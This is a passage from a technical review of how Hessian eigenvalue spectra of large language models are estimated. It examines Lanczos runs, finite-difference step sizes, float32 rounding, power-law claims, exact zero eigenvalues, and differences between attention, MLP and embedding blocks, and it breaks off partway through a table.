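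Ten steps with one probe return ten Ritz values, although in the introduction Granziol promises "hundreds of leading Hessian eigenvalues" for the 70-billion-parameter model. Ten steps also guarantee very little about the rest of the spectrum. Chen and colleagues' bound on the average distance between estimated and true eigenvalues is still 63% of the whole eigenvalue range after ten steps. They also construct a matrix with evenly spaced eigenvalues for which ten multiplications always leave an error above 1.2% of the range.

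Ghosts may appear even with ten steps. On news text, Granziol's run on the 70-billion-parameter model returned Ritz values of about −72,160 and −71,472. The second had a weight of $1.2\times10^{-15}$, compared with about $1.4\times10^{-11}$ expected for one eigenvalue among 70 billion. A random probe would give a real eigenvalue a weight as low as the one observed less than 1% of the time, so −71,472 is probably a ghost that had not yet converged. Granziol applies the same reasoning to an outlier with a weight of $10^{-27}$ that appeared in one run on the smaller model.

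Granziol derives a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in the weights for ten steps in float32, assuming that the error in each entry of an eigenvector is proportional to that entry. But the loss of orthogonality, which he bounds at about $6\times10^{-7}$, does not shrink for small entries. The weight is the square of an entry, and for a single eigenvalue of a 70-billion-parameter model that entry is only about $4\times10^{-6}$. If the full error reached it, the weight would be off by about a third, and weights below $4\times10^{-13}$ would be meaningless. Granziol considers the classical bounds too pessimistic because many outliers have weights close to one divided by the number of parameters. That is good evidence that the weights of those outliers are accurate, but not that much smaller weights are.

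### Choosing the finite-difference step

HessFormer's double backpropagation has no step size. With finite differences, a large step measures the curvature too far from the current weights, and a small step gives two gradients so similar that rounding errors dominate their difference. Expanding both gradients in powers of $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}=Hv+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{6}\nabla\big(D_v^3L\big)+\dots,$$

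where $D_v^3L$ is the third derivative of the loss along $v$. The terms with even powers cancel. In the two-weight example with $v=(1,1)$, the extra term is $2\varepsilon^2$ in each entry, which is why $\varepsilon=0.1$ gave 4.02 instead of 4.

Let $G$ be the length of the gradient, $A$ the length of $\nabla(D_v^3L)$ and $u$ the relative precision of the number format, about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ for float32. Each gradient has a rounding error of about $uG$, and the division by $2\varepsilon$ magnifies it. The total error is then roughly

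$$E(\varepsilon)\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2A}{6}+\frac{uG}{\varepsilon}.$$

Setting the derivative $\varepsilon A/3-uG/\varepsilon^2$ to zero gives $\varepsilon^\star=(3uG/A)^{1/3}$. Granziol and Juarev give the same formula without the factor of 3. For float32 they recommend steps between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$ and expect errors of about $10^{-5}$. For bfloat16, whose precision is about $3.9\times10^{-3}$, the best step is about 0.1 and the error about 0.01.

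These recommendations depend on the ratio $A/G$, which nobody knows in advance. With $G=1$ and float32, the two errors are:

| Step $\varepsilon$ | Rounding error | Truncation error if $A=1$ | Truncation error if $A=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.012 | $1.7\times10^{-11}$ | $1.7\times10^{-7}$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.0012 | $1.7\times10^{-9}$ | $1.7\times10^{-5}$ |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.00012 | $1.7\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0017 |
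| $10^{-2}$ | 0.000012 | $1.7\times10^{-5}$ | 0.17 |

Granziol and Juarev tested a range of steps on Pythia-160M, using text from the Pile (the model's training dataset) and full re-orthogonalisation. Clear outliers appeared for steps between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, but at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, without outliers. The total error in the last column of the table fits this pattern. It is similar at $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, about seven to ten times larger at $10^{-5}$ and about a hundred times larger at $10^{-2}$. The theoretical range overlaps with the working range only at $10^{-3}$, and the upper end of the theoretical range fails, possibly because the loss has much larger high-order derivatives than the recommendation assumes.

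It is easy to see why too small a step produces something like a random matrix. Each computed product is then mostly rounding error, which behaves like a new random vector of some length $\rho$. With full re-orthogonalisation, every $\alpha_k$ is close to 0 and every $\beta_k$ close to $\rho$, and the eigenvalues of $T_m$ are

$$\theta_j=2\rho\cos\frac{j\pi}{m+1},\qquad j=1,\dots,m.$$

When a Lanczos run consists of noise, its Ritz values are symmetric around zero and their weights trace out a semicircle. After ten Lanczos steps, the outermost values are $\pm1.92\rho$, where $\rho$ is the norm of the noise in each Hessian-vector product, and each has a weight of 1.4%. A real isolated eigenvalue of Pythia-160M would have a weight of about $6\times10^{-9}$, so the weights can reveal such a run. Too large a finite-difference step also makes the estimate fail, because the truncation error is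 cubic in $v$. Doubling $v$ makes this error eight times larger, whereas a matrix-vector product would only double.

Granziol and Juarev also derive a bound on the errors in the Ritz values, which becomes smaller as the model grows. It assumes that the finite-difference errors are unbiased and independent from one step to the next. That may be reasonable for rounding errors but not for truncation errors, which are biased in a direction that depends on $v$, so the tests are better evidence than the bound. A second test, on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, gave a fairly consistent spectrum over the same range of steps. Granziol and Juarev conclude that curvature becomes more stable in larger models, but two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

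### Can float32 represent the shift in a 120-billion-parameter model?

Granziol and Juarev used $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ for the 120-billion-parameter model too. But the probe has length 1 for every model size, so its typical entry and the resulting shift in each weight shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. For $n=1.2\times10^{11}$, a typical entry is $2.9\times10^{-6}$ and the shift is $2.9\times10^{-10}$.

Neighbouring float32 numbers near 0.01 are $9.3\times10^{-10}$ apart, so a weight of 0.01 has to move by at least half of that, $4.7\times10^{-10}$, or it rounds back. The typical shift in the largest model is smaller than this. The same $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 shifts a typical weight by $7.9\times10^{-9}$, or about 8.5 spacings, in Pythia-160M and by about 2.9 spacings in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Step sizes that worked in those two tests therefore may not work in larger models. The largest model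 would need $\varepsilon\approx0.0027$ to shift each weight as far as in Pythia-160M.

The result still has some value even if the calculation describes the real run. The spacing is finer for smaller weights, so a typical shift does register for weights below about 0.0078. The entries of a Gaussian probe also vary, so some shifts are larger than typical. When the published algorithm applies its three shifts to weights near 0.01, about 58% of them never move and the rest move by whole spacings, but the resulting displacement still has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the intended one (1 would mean the same direction). Hardly any weights above 0.03 would move. Later Lanczos vectors may do better because they turn towards the outlier eigenvectors, which have larger entries if they are concentrated on relatively few weights. The final shift does not always return a weight to its starting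 value, but the difference is only one part in ten million.

The problem would be far worse with weights in bfloat16, where the spacing near 0.01 is $6.1\times10^{-5}$, about 200,000 times the shift. Almost no weight would move, so the two gradients would be identical except for small random differences between GPU computations, and dividing by $2\times10^{-4}$ would magnify those differences 5,000 times. Even Pythia-160M would fail in bfloat16, since its weights would need shifts thousands of times larger. The successful tests therefore probably used float32 weights, with the bfloat16 in their descriptions referring to the stored Lanczos vectors.

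For the 120-billion-parameter run, Granziol and Juarev do not state the precision of the weights or describe any rescaling of the probe. The run produced very large negative eigenvalues, so the products were not all zero, but it is unclear whether those eigenvalues describe the model or partly reflect rounding. Granziol and Juarev point to the small number of steps and the absence of obvious artefacts, but they did not test another step size or precision at this scale. The Ritz weights could help, because a real isolated eigenvalue would have a weight of about $8\times10^{-12}$, whereas ten steps of pure noise without re-orthogonalisation would give the outermost values weights of about $4\times10^{-6}$. Repeating the run with $\varepsilon=0.003$ would be a more direct check.

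### How much text, and which text?

The loss is an average over text, so a small sample gives a noisy Hessian. In a simple model, the noise is a random symmetric $n \times n$ matrix whose entries have standard deviation $\sigma$, and its eigenvalues range from $-2\sigma\sqrt n$ to $2\sigma\sqrt n$. Since $\sigma$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, using 30 times more text makes this range about 5.5 times narrower. Noise can therefore widen the bulk, create negative eigenvalues and hide small outliers.

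Granziol and Juarev measured nearly the same Hessian spectrum for Pythia-160M with 1,000 examples from the Pile, each up to 2,048 tokens long, as with a sample 30 times larger. They infer that individual entries of the Hessian vary little between samples, which would explain why compression methods work with small calibration sets.

Granziol got a different result with HessFormer. On news text, the number of outliers in the 1.5-billion-parameter model grew with the sample size, whereas in earlier work on image classifiers it had hardly changed. There were no outliers on random tokens. For a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the negative eigenvalues disappeared as the sample from the Pile grew. On Wikipedia text, which he treats as data the model had not trained on, a larger sample shrank all the eigenvalues, but large negative ones remained.

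These findings are compatible if Granziol's samples were small enough for noise to matter but the sample of 1,000 examples was not. More text would then reduce the noise and reveal outliers it had hidden. Ghost eigenvalues could also explain the growing number of outliers, because HessFormer's distributed runs do not re-orthogonalise, while the tests on Pythia-160M did. Either way, stability in one small model on its own training data is weak evidence of stability in a large model on unfamiliar text.

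Granziol also used only one probe in the largest runs and did not repeat them with other random vectors or other data, so their noise was not measured. He expects this to make little difference because large random vectors average out, which holds for the bulk but not for the weight of a single outlier. He did repeat one smaller measurement with five seeds. The share of entries below $10^{-10}$ in a randomly chosen column of the 12-billion-parameter model's Hessian ranged from 8% to 25%. A column is a much smaller sample than a full probe, so this range overstates the uncertainty in the bulk.

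For the 120-billion-parameter model, Granziol and Juarev used text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in sequences of only 64 tokens. They lacked the resources to vary the sample size, and they call the plot "only indicative". With at most 63 tokens of context, the model predicts less accurately than it would in the middle of a long document, which could enlarge the residual term and with it the negative eigenvalues. Granziol varied the sequence length in HessFormer and found little effect, but he used random tokens, where extra context does not help prediction.

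## How much of the spectrum lies near zero, and is it exactly zero?

In the whole-model estimates published so far, nearly all eigenvalues are tiny compared with the largest ones. For one model with 70 billion weights, the estimate puts all but about 50 eigenvalues in a single spike near zero. The published runs cannot show whether the eigenvalues in that spike are exactly zero, because rounding errors may be larger than the values they would have to distinguish from zero.

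The table lists the runs in order of model size. The shapes are as the researchers describe them.

| Model | Weights | Text | Lanczos steps | Shape | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 125 million | 245,760 tokens | 100 | Much like an image network | Zhang and colleagues |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 1,000 examples from the Pile | not stated | Isolated outliers | Granziol and Juarev |
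| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | The Pile | not stated | Similar over a tenfold range of step sizes | Granziol and Juarev |
| Qwen, distilled by DeepSeek | 1.5 billion | Random tokens | 30 | Peak near zero, no outliers | Granziol |
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | The Pile, Wikipedia | 20 | Peak near zero, with large negative outliers on Wikipedia | Granziol |
| Llama, distilled by DeepSeek | 70 billion | WikiText, news | 10 | One node near zero, outliers on both sides | Granziol |
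| OpenAI's open model | 120 billion | WikiText-2, 64-token sequences | 10 | Very large negative outliers | Granziol and Juarev |

The GPT-2 result is now mostly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why plain gradient descent trains transformers so much worse than Adam does. Transformers and image networks had similar whole-model spectra, which did not explain the difference, so they examined the spectra of individual blocks.

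The shape of the spectrum also depends on the text. On random tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had no outliers, and the density in one setting resembled the semicircle of a random matrix. On news text, Granziol found a decay that looked like a power law.

### Is there a gap between the outliers and the bulk?

The older description, from image networks, is a bulk of eigenvalues near zero plus a few outliers. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, call this description rough. They report that the eigenvalues of well-trained networks, including language models, follow a power law. Number the positive eigenvalues from the largest down. In a power law, the $k$-th one is

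$$\lambda_k=\lambda_1k^{-s},$$

which is a straight line with slope $-s$ when both axes are logarithmic. The number of eigenvalues above some value $\lambda$ is $(\lambda_1/\lambda)^{1/s}$, so the density falls off as $\lambda^{-(1+1/s)}$. There is no gap anywhere, and the number of "outliers" depends on where one decides to stop counting.

The exponent $s$ matters a great deal. Suppose a model has 70 billion eigenvalues, all positive, and the largest is 20,000:

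| Exponent $s$ | Eigenvalues above 1 | Smallest eigenvalue | Share of the trace in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 million | 0.076 | 0.002% |
| 1 | 20,000 | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | 18% |
| 2 | 141 | $4\times10^{-18}$ | 99% |

No eigenvalue is exactly zero in any of the three cases, but in the last case most are too small to distinguish from zero in a float32 computation. With $s=2$, the power law is also hard to distinguish from a spectrum with a few outliers and a bulk.

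Tang and colleagues also argue that a power law implies a robust low-dimensional subspace, meaning a small set of steep directions that stays nearly the same when the data or weights change slightly. The spacing of the eigenvalues makes this plausible, because a small change to a matrix barely rotates an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is far from all the others but can thoroughly mix eigenvectors whose eigenvalues nearly coincide. For $s=1$, the gap between the first and second eigenvalues is half of $\lambda_1$, while the gap between the 1,000th and 1,001st is about a millionth of $\lambda_1$.

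They explain the power law with a maximum-entropy argument, as Xie, Tang and colleagues had done in 2022. The textbook version fixes the average logarithm of the eigenvalues and finds the most spread-out distribution that satisfies this constraint, which is a power law. Because zero has no finite logarithm and negative numbers have no real one, an argument of this form can describe the positive part of a spectrum but can't determine whether other eigenvalues are exactly zero.

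Tang and colleagues' boldest claim is about generalisation, and they word it more strongly in one place than in another. In the conference proceedings, they write that the power-law structure of a language model "can effectively predict generalization during training", and that the usual sharpness measures are nearly useless for this. On the website of ByteDance's research group, they write that the structure can "often predict generalization during training in some occasions" and that sharpness measures largely fail. The plain-language summary of *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* on the conference website mentions a relation to generalisation but no prediction. The weaker wording is safer to rely on. Even the stronger wording concerns "a given LLM" during its training, not the ranking of finished models by how well they generalise.

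According to Granziol and Juarev, the networks in this work have between 100 million and a billion parameters. Memory is one reason they are not larger. Fitting a line through 1,000 eigenvalues requires at least 1,000 Lanczos steps, and re-orthogonalisation requires storing 1,000 vectors. Those vectors take up 400 gigabytes for a network with 100 million parameters and 280 terabytes for one with 70 billion.

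*Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on compression, offers indirect support from a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. It treats only the singular values of each weight matrix as parameters, sets all curvature between layers to zero and sorts the remaining eigenvalues by magnitude. Most of them lie below a power-law curve, which is weaker evidence than a fit because eigenvalues of exactly zero would also lie below it. The model has fewer than a million singular values, so the test covers about 0.01% of its dimensions. The smallest eigenvalues drop more steeply than the curve, and the paper suggests this may be because rounding turns eigenvalues that should be zero into small non-zero numbers.

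A straight line on logarithmic axes is also weaker evidence of a power law than it appears. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) fitted power laws to the tails of layer eigenvalues in GPT-2, GPT-2 Large, Pythia-1B and two image models, and compared each fit with rival distributions in a likelihood-ratio test. Most comparisons were inconclusive, and those that favored the power law were typically against the exponential distribution. These eigenvalues appear to come from the weight matrices, not the Hessian, so the result does not contradict Tang and colleagues. It would be reasonable to apply the same test to a power-law fit to a Hessian.

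Large-scale Lanczos runs cannot show whether the eigenvalues near zero are exactly zero. After ten steps, a power-law spectrum and one with a true gap would both appear as a spike near zero and a few outliers.

### Fifty directions out of seventy billion

Granziol published the Ritz values and weights for the 70-billion-parameter model, so readers can check what the spike consists of. Both runs used one probe and ten steps. The first used a 25% sample of WikiText, and the second used a 1% sample of a news dataset. The table shows about half of the Ritz values from each run. The last column is the weight multiplied by 70 billion.

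| Text | Ritz value | Weight | Estimated number of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | −82,221.5 | $2.3\times10^{-11}$ | 1.6 |
| WikiText | −36,873.0 | $4.8\times10^{-11}$ | 3.4 |
| WikiText | −7,015.3 | $2.0\times10^{-10}$ | 14 |
| WikiText | 0.0145 | 1.0000 | 70 billion |
| WikiText | 4,249.3 | $3.7\times10^{-10}$ | 26 |
| WikiText | 21,408.3 | $8.0\times10^{-12}$ | 0.6 |
| News | −72,159.5 | $1.4\times10^{-13}$ | 0.01 |
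| News | −3,630.3 | $5.0\times10^{-11}$ | 3.5 |
| News | 0.0000011 | 1.0000 | 70 billion |
| News | 1,863.7 | $3.0\times10^{-10}$ | 21 |
| News | 23,685.9 | $1.1\times10^{-12}$ | 0.08 |

In the WikiText run, the nine Ritz values away from zero have a total weight of $7.1\times10^{-10}$, which corresponds to about 50 eigenvalues. In the news run, the total is $3.7\times10^{-10}$, or 26 eigenvalues. Granziol rounds this weight to $10^{-10}$, or seven eigenvalues, which is several times too low for both runs.

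A classical inequality for quadrature rules of this kind bounds the share of the spectrum beyond any node by the total weight at and beyond it. In exact arithmetic, then, only about 50 eigenvalues can lie outside the interval from −7,015 to 4,249, apart from the sampling error of a single probe. The weights also limit the eigenvalues inside this wide interval. The average squared eigenvalue is the sum of each weight times its squared Ritz value, which for WikiText is 0.354. If a fraction $p$ of the eigenvalues had magnitudes above 10, they would contribute at least $100p$ to this average, so $p$ is at most 0.35%. This still allows up to 250 million eigenvalues with magnitudes above 10, which is not near zero for someone choosing a damping term.

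The overall shape of the spectrum did not depend much on the data. Granziol saw the same large negative outliers on the Pile and with samples as large as his compute budget allowed. One of his plots for this model used only four steps, to limit compute.

### Is 0.0145 different from zero?

The Ritz value in the spike is nearly the average of all the eigenvalues there. The WikiText run would have produced almost the same table if half of them were exactly zero and the other half were 0.029. An average of 0.0000011 could equally come from 70 billion tiny positive eigenvalues, a mixture of zeros and larger values, or positive and negative values that almost cancel.

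The two averages are 13,000 times apart. Granziol treats the larger one as unusual and expects that another random seed would more probably give something like the smaller one. But the choice of probe cannot explain such a difference. With $n$ weights and an average squared eigenvalue $m_2$, the estimated mean of the spectrum varies between probes with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2m_2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.354}{7\times10^{10}}}\approx3\times10^{-6}.$$

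Another seed would have moved 0.0145 by a few millionths.

Rounding is a better candidate. Granziol does ask whether $1.1\times10^{-6}$ counts as zero, and compares it with $1.2\times10^{-7}$, the machine epsilon of float32. He finds that it is about ten times larger and leaves the question open. However, machine epsilon is a relative error. Standard algorithms for the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix guarantee an absolute error that is proportional to the largest eigenvalue, however small the eigenvalue one is interested in. Here that error is about

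$$1.2\times10^{-7}\times82{,}222\approx0.01 .$$

Judging by the published numbers, this seems to apply. Between 65,536 and 131,072, float32 numbers are 1/128 apart, and all four Ritz values in that range (two from each run) are multiples of 1/128 to the printed precision. Values stored with more digits would almost never all be multiples of 1/128 by chance. So the program evidently stored its Ritz values in float32, and probably also computed them from the ten-by-ten matrix $T_{10}$ in that format.

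On this reading, 0.0145 is about one and a half times the expected error and may well be entirely error. The value from the news run is thousands of times smaller than the guaranteed accuracy. It could still be right, because eigenvalue routines often do better than their guarantee on matrices whose entries grow steadily down the diagonal, but its small size is not evidence that the bulk is flat to one part in a million. Alternatively, the average curvature could really be 0.0145 on WikiText and thousands of times lower on news text, but that seems unlikely because the largest outliers in the two runs have similar sizes.

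Checking this would take almost no computation. The first Lanczos coefficient, $\alpha_1=v^\top Hv$, equals the probe's estimate of the average eigenvalue. The program computes it before finding the eigenvalues of $T_{10}$, so this error does not affect it, but Granziol does not report its value. Solving the ten-by-ten eigenvalue problem in 64-bit arithmetic would remove the error and takes well under a second.

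The share of the spectrum counted as zero therefore depends as much on the threshold as on the data. Li and colleagues, in the 3-bit training work described earlier, counted every Ritz value between −0.001 and 0.001 as zero. Their rule would classify 0% of the 70-billion-parameter model's spectrum as zero in the WikiText run and almost 100% in the news run.

### The bulk's share of the trace

A related question is whether the few steep directions or the many flat ones account for most of the total curvature. Influence functions and complexity measures depend on the answer, and the table of power laws above shows how widely it could vary. Each Ritz value contributes its value times its weight times 70 billion to the trace:

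| | Spike near zero | The other nine Ritz values | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 1,015,000,000 | −350,000 | 1,015,000,000 |
| News | 79,000 | 40,000 | 119,000 |

The spike seems to account for the entire trace on WikiText and two thirds of it on news text. Neither figure is reliable, because an error of 0.01 in the spike's position, multiplied by 70 billion, changes the trace by 700 million, which is 2,000 times the combined contribution of the outliers.

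Better arithmetic would not be enough, because the outliers are also uncertain. The probe in the news run was almost at right angles to the direction with the Ritz value −72,160, so that value received only one hundredth of the weight of a single eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue does lie there, it contributes −72,160 to the true trace, but the estimate included only about −700. Correcting this alone would lower the estimated trace from 119,000 to about 47,000 and raise the spike's share of it to 166%. The share can exceed 100% because negative eigenvalues cancel positive ones in the trace.

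For WikiText, a single probe in exact arithmetic estimates the trace with a standard deviation of about 220,000. A hundred probes would reduce this to 22,000. Each probe needs only one Hessian-vector product, so a hundred probes take as much computation as ten of these Lanczos runs. Dividing the trace between bulk and outliers also requires the individual outlier eigenvalues, and therefore longer runs with re-orthogonalisation.

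### The 120-billion-parameter model

Granziol and Juarev published the spectral density of OpenAI's open model only as a plot, without the Ritz values and weights, so the count above cannot be repeated for it. Besides the short sequences and the doubts about float32 described earlier, two features of this run are relevant to exact zeros.

The first is the method. Finite differences average the curvature over a short stretch around the weights. The loss $a^2+b^4$ from the introduction has an eigenvalue of exactly zero along $b$. Its gradient there is $4b^3$, and the central difference with step $\varepsilon$ gives

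$$\frac{4\varepsilon^3-4(-\varepsilon)^3}{2\varepsilon}=4\varepsilon^2 .$$

For $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, the result is $4\times10^{-8}$. This error is harmless for most purposes, but finite differences can therefore turn a zero eigenvalue into a small positive one even in exact arithmetic.

The second is the architecture. OpenAI's model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the parallel MLPs in a layer. If no token in the sample reaches a particular expert, the loss does not depend on that expert's weights, and the corresponding rows and columns of the Hessian are exactly zero. With a small sample, a mixture-of-experts model may have many such zeros that would disappear with more text. Granziol and Juarev do not report how many experts their sample reached.

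### What one column of the Hessian adds

Multiplying the Hessian by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns one of its columns. Granziol used this to test whether the matrix could be banded, meaning that all its non-zero entries lie close to the diagonal. A banded matrix must be sparse, so he counted the entries below various thresholds in a randomly chosen column. The table gives the results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and for Pythia-12B, each on a 5% data sample.

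| Magnitude below | Qwen-32B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-12}$ | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 28.8% | 5.9% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 87.5% | 37.4% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| $10^{-7}$ | 99.99% | 100.0% |

Nearly all entries in the column are smaller than the machine epsilon of float32, so Granziol concludes that the Hessian is sparse to within machine precision. This again confuses relative and absolute error. Float32 can represent numbers far smaller than $10^{-12}$, and only a few percent of the entries were below $10^{-12}$. The column consists of small numbers, many of which may be rounding or sampling noise. Granziol found that the entries were larger when he used less text, which is consistent with sampling noise.

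The fraction of near-zero entries also varies a lot between columns. In the five-seed repeat of the Pythia measurement described earlier, between 50% and 88% of the entries were below $10^{-9}$, compared with 37% in the table.

Even precise measurements of the entries would be little guide to the eigenvalues, because small entries can produce large eigenvalues and sparse matrices can have full rank. A matrix with 32.8 billion rows in which every entry is $10^{-9}$ is completely sparse by the test's standard. Yet the vector with equal entries is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $32.8\times10^9\times10^{-9}=32.8$, and all the other eigenvalues are exactly zero. A diagonal matrix of the same size with $10^{-9}$ in every diagonal position is about as sparse and narrowly banded as a non-zero matrix can be, but it has no zero eigenvalue.

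A single column may also miss the high-curvature part of the matrix, because most columns contain no large entries if the large outliers involve relatively few weights. In a column with 32.8 billion entries, the 0.01% above $10^{-7}$ still amount to more than three million entries.

### Zeros that must exist

Some eigenvalues are known to be exactly zero without measurement, at least at a point where the gradient vanishes, because certain changes to the weights leave the network's function unchanged. In the two-weight network, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ was such a change. Transformers have larger versions of this symmetry. An attention head computes a value vector for each token and later multiplies it by an output matrix. Multiplying the value vectors by any invertible matrix $A$ and the output matrix by $A^{-1}$ leaves the model's function unchanged.

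In the smallest GPT-2, value vectors have 64 entries, so $A$ has $64^2=4{,}096$ adjustable numbers, and each gives a direction in which the loss stays constant. Queries and keys have the same symmetry and add another 4,096 per head. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each, so it has about 1.2 million of these flat directions, equal to just under 1% of the number of weights.

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, known symmetries make a much smaller share of the weight directions flat. The 64 heads in each layer share eight sets of values, each 128 entries wide, which gives $8\times128^2=131{,}072$ flat directions per layer and 10.5 million across 80 layers, or 0.015% of the weights. Queries, keys and MLPs add a few million more. These symmetries therefore explain less than 0.1% of the spike, and whether its other eigenvalues are exactly zero depends on what the model has learned.

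A trained model's gradient on a finite sample of text is also not exactly zero, which makes the curvature along these directions small but not zero. The exact product of the Hessian and a flat direction can still be calculated from the gradient. For the two-weight network, differentiating the identity $L(ca,b/c)=L(a,b)$ shows that the Hessian times the flat direction $(a,-b)$ equals $(-\partial L/\partial a,\ \partial L/\partial b)$. The same calculation works for an attention head. A program could multiply a large model's Hessian by one of its 10.5 million known flat directions and compare the output with the value calculated from the gradient. The discrepancy would measure how large a computed product must be to count as different from zero.

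## Do attention, MLP and embedding weights have different spectra?

Before training, the parameter blocks of a transformer have very different spectra, and the differences seem to shrink as training proceeds. The spectrum of the whole model, with its spike near zero and a few outliers, can't show this because it doesn't identify which weights the outliers belong to. Zhang and colleagues therefore studied individual blocks to explain the advantage of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, over stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Unlike SGD, Adam gives each weight its own step size.

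### Comparing the blocks pair by pair

Zhang and colleagues studied two convolutional image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG16, and four transformers: GPT-2, a smaller GPT-2 with 11 million weights, BERT, and ViT-base, which classifies images. They defined blocks by how the PyTorch code stores the weights, so a layer's query, key and value matrices are separate blocks in GPT-2 and BERT but form one block in ViT-base and the small GPT-2. GPT-2 had too many blocks to measure them all, so they measured only the embedding matrix and the attention and MLP matrices of layers 1, 4, 8 and 12. They used as many probes and Lanczos steps for each block as for the whole model.

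To fit several blocks into one plot, they divided each spectrum by its tenth-largest eigenvalue. Four blocks of VGG16 then had nearly the same shape, while BERT's embedding, attention and MLP blocks looked clearly different. They put a number on the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two densities $p$ and $q$ through their average $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\int p\ln\frac pm+\tfrac12\int q\ln\frac qm .$$

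The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical densities and $\ln 2\approx0.69$ (1 with base-2 logarithms) for densities that do not overlap. The Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root, so it cannot exceed 1 either. Zhang and colleagues averaged their values over all pairs of blocks. The weights are untrained except in the third row.

| Network | Blocks compared | Average "distance" | SGD compared with Adam |
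|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 16 | 0.09 | Similar |
| ResNet18 | 18 | 0.10 | Similar |
| GPT-2, pretrained | 25 | 18.84 | Slower, similar final loss |
| MLP-Mixer | not stated | 34.90 | Worse |
| BERT | 16 | 53.38 | Worse |
| GPT-2 | 25 | 83.23 | Worse |
| ViT-base | 14 | 286.41 | Worse |

### An average of 286 on a scale that ends at 1

Zhang and colleagues never define the scale of these numbers, and most are too large to be standard Jensen-Shannon distances. Their heatmaps of individual pairs do not help, because the colour scale stops at 3. An average of 83 or 286 means that at least some pairs are far above 3, and a few extreme pairs may account for most of the average.

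A likely cause is a missing factor in the numerical integral. A program evaluates both densities on a grid of points, adds up the terms $p\ln(p/m)$, and should multiply the sum by the spacing between points. If it skips the multiplication, two densities that do not overlap give $0.69/0.01=69$ on a grid with spacing 0.01, and 690 with spacing 0.001. An average of 286 would require a spacing below about 0.0024. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the inflation could differ between networks, because Zhang and colleagues ran their grid from the smallest Ritz value to the largest and the spacing could therefore vary.

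The divergence also depends on the smoothing width, which was chosen by eye. Suppose one block has all its eigenvalues in a narrow spike at 0 and another has all of them in a narrow spike at 0.01. With a smoothing width of 0.001 the curves hardly overlap and the divergence is 0.69, but with a width of 0.1 the divergence is about 0.001.

With the fast ten-step version of the method instead of the full one, BERT's average rose from 53 to 99 and ResNet18's from 0.10 to 0.36. BERT's average was still 277 times ResNet18's, compared with more than 500 times in the full version. The gap between convolutional networks and transformers is therefore probably real, but the order among the transformers is less certain.

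It is also unclear whether the distances use the spectra before or after division by the tenth-largest eigenvalue. The division removes differences in overall size. If one block's eigenvalues were all 1,000 times larger than another's, the normalised spectra would be identical and the distance would be zero, although a single step size would suit the two blocks very badly.

### Which blocks differ?

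The heatmaps compare every pair, but their colours stop at 3, so they are a poor guide to which pairs differ most. In an artificial test, Zhang and colleagues drew 25 eigenvalues from each of four GPT-2 blocks, then shifted and rescaled them all to lie between 1 and 5,000. The eigenvalues from the embedding matrix ended up between 4,900 and 5,000. Those from a query matrix, a value matrix and an MLP matrix were all below about 30, with those from the query matrix bunched most tightly. When the researchers did the same with four convolutional layers of ResNet18, each layer's eigenvalues spread over the whole range.

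On this evidence, the embedding spectrum differs much more from the attention and MLP spectra than those two differ from each other. But 25 values from a matrix with more than 38 million entries will almost never include an outlier, and after the shift only their relative positions are meaningful.

### The formulas for one attention layer

Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, derived the Hessian of a single attention layer exactly. Their layer has one head and feeds straight into a squared-error loss. If the rows of $X$ are the input vectors of the $L$ tokens, its output is

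$$F=A\,X\,W_V,\qquad A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_QW_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d_K}}\right),$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the query, key and value weights, and $d_K$ is the length of a query vector. The attention pattern $A$ says how much each token draws on every other token.

The value weights do not appear in $A$, so for a fixed query and key the output is linear in $W_V$ and its second derivative is zero. The residual term of the Hessian, which Ormaniec and colleagues call the functional Hessian, multiplies exactly that second derivative by the prediction error. It therefore vanishes in the value block, whatever the error. What remains is the Gauss-Newton part,

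$$H(W_V,W_V)=\frac{2}{L\,d_V}\,(AX)^\top(AX)\otimes I,$$

with $d_V$ the length of a token's vector and $\otimes I$ meaning that the same matrix repeats for every output entry. This block cannot have a negative eigenvalue. It has the same form as the corresponding block of a linear MLP, in which $X^\top X$ takes the place of $(AX)^\top(AX)$ in the first layer.

The query weights sit inside the softmax, where the input enters twice, and the result then multiplies the input once more. The first derivative of the output with respect to $W_Q$ thus contains three factors of $X$, and the Gauss-Newton block, which is quadratic in that derivative, contains six. Counting the explicit factors in the formulas gives this comparison:

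| Block | Factors of the input, Gauss-Newton part | Factors of the input, residual part |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | none (the block is zero) |
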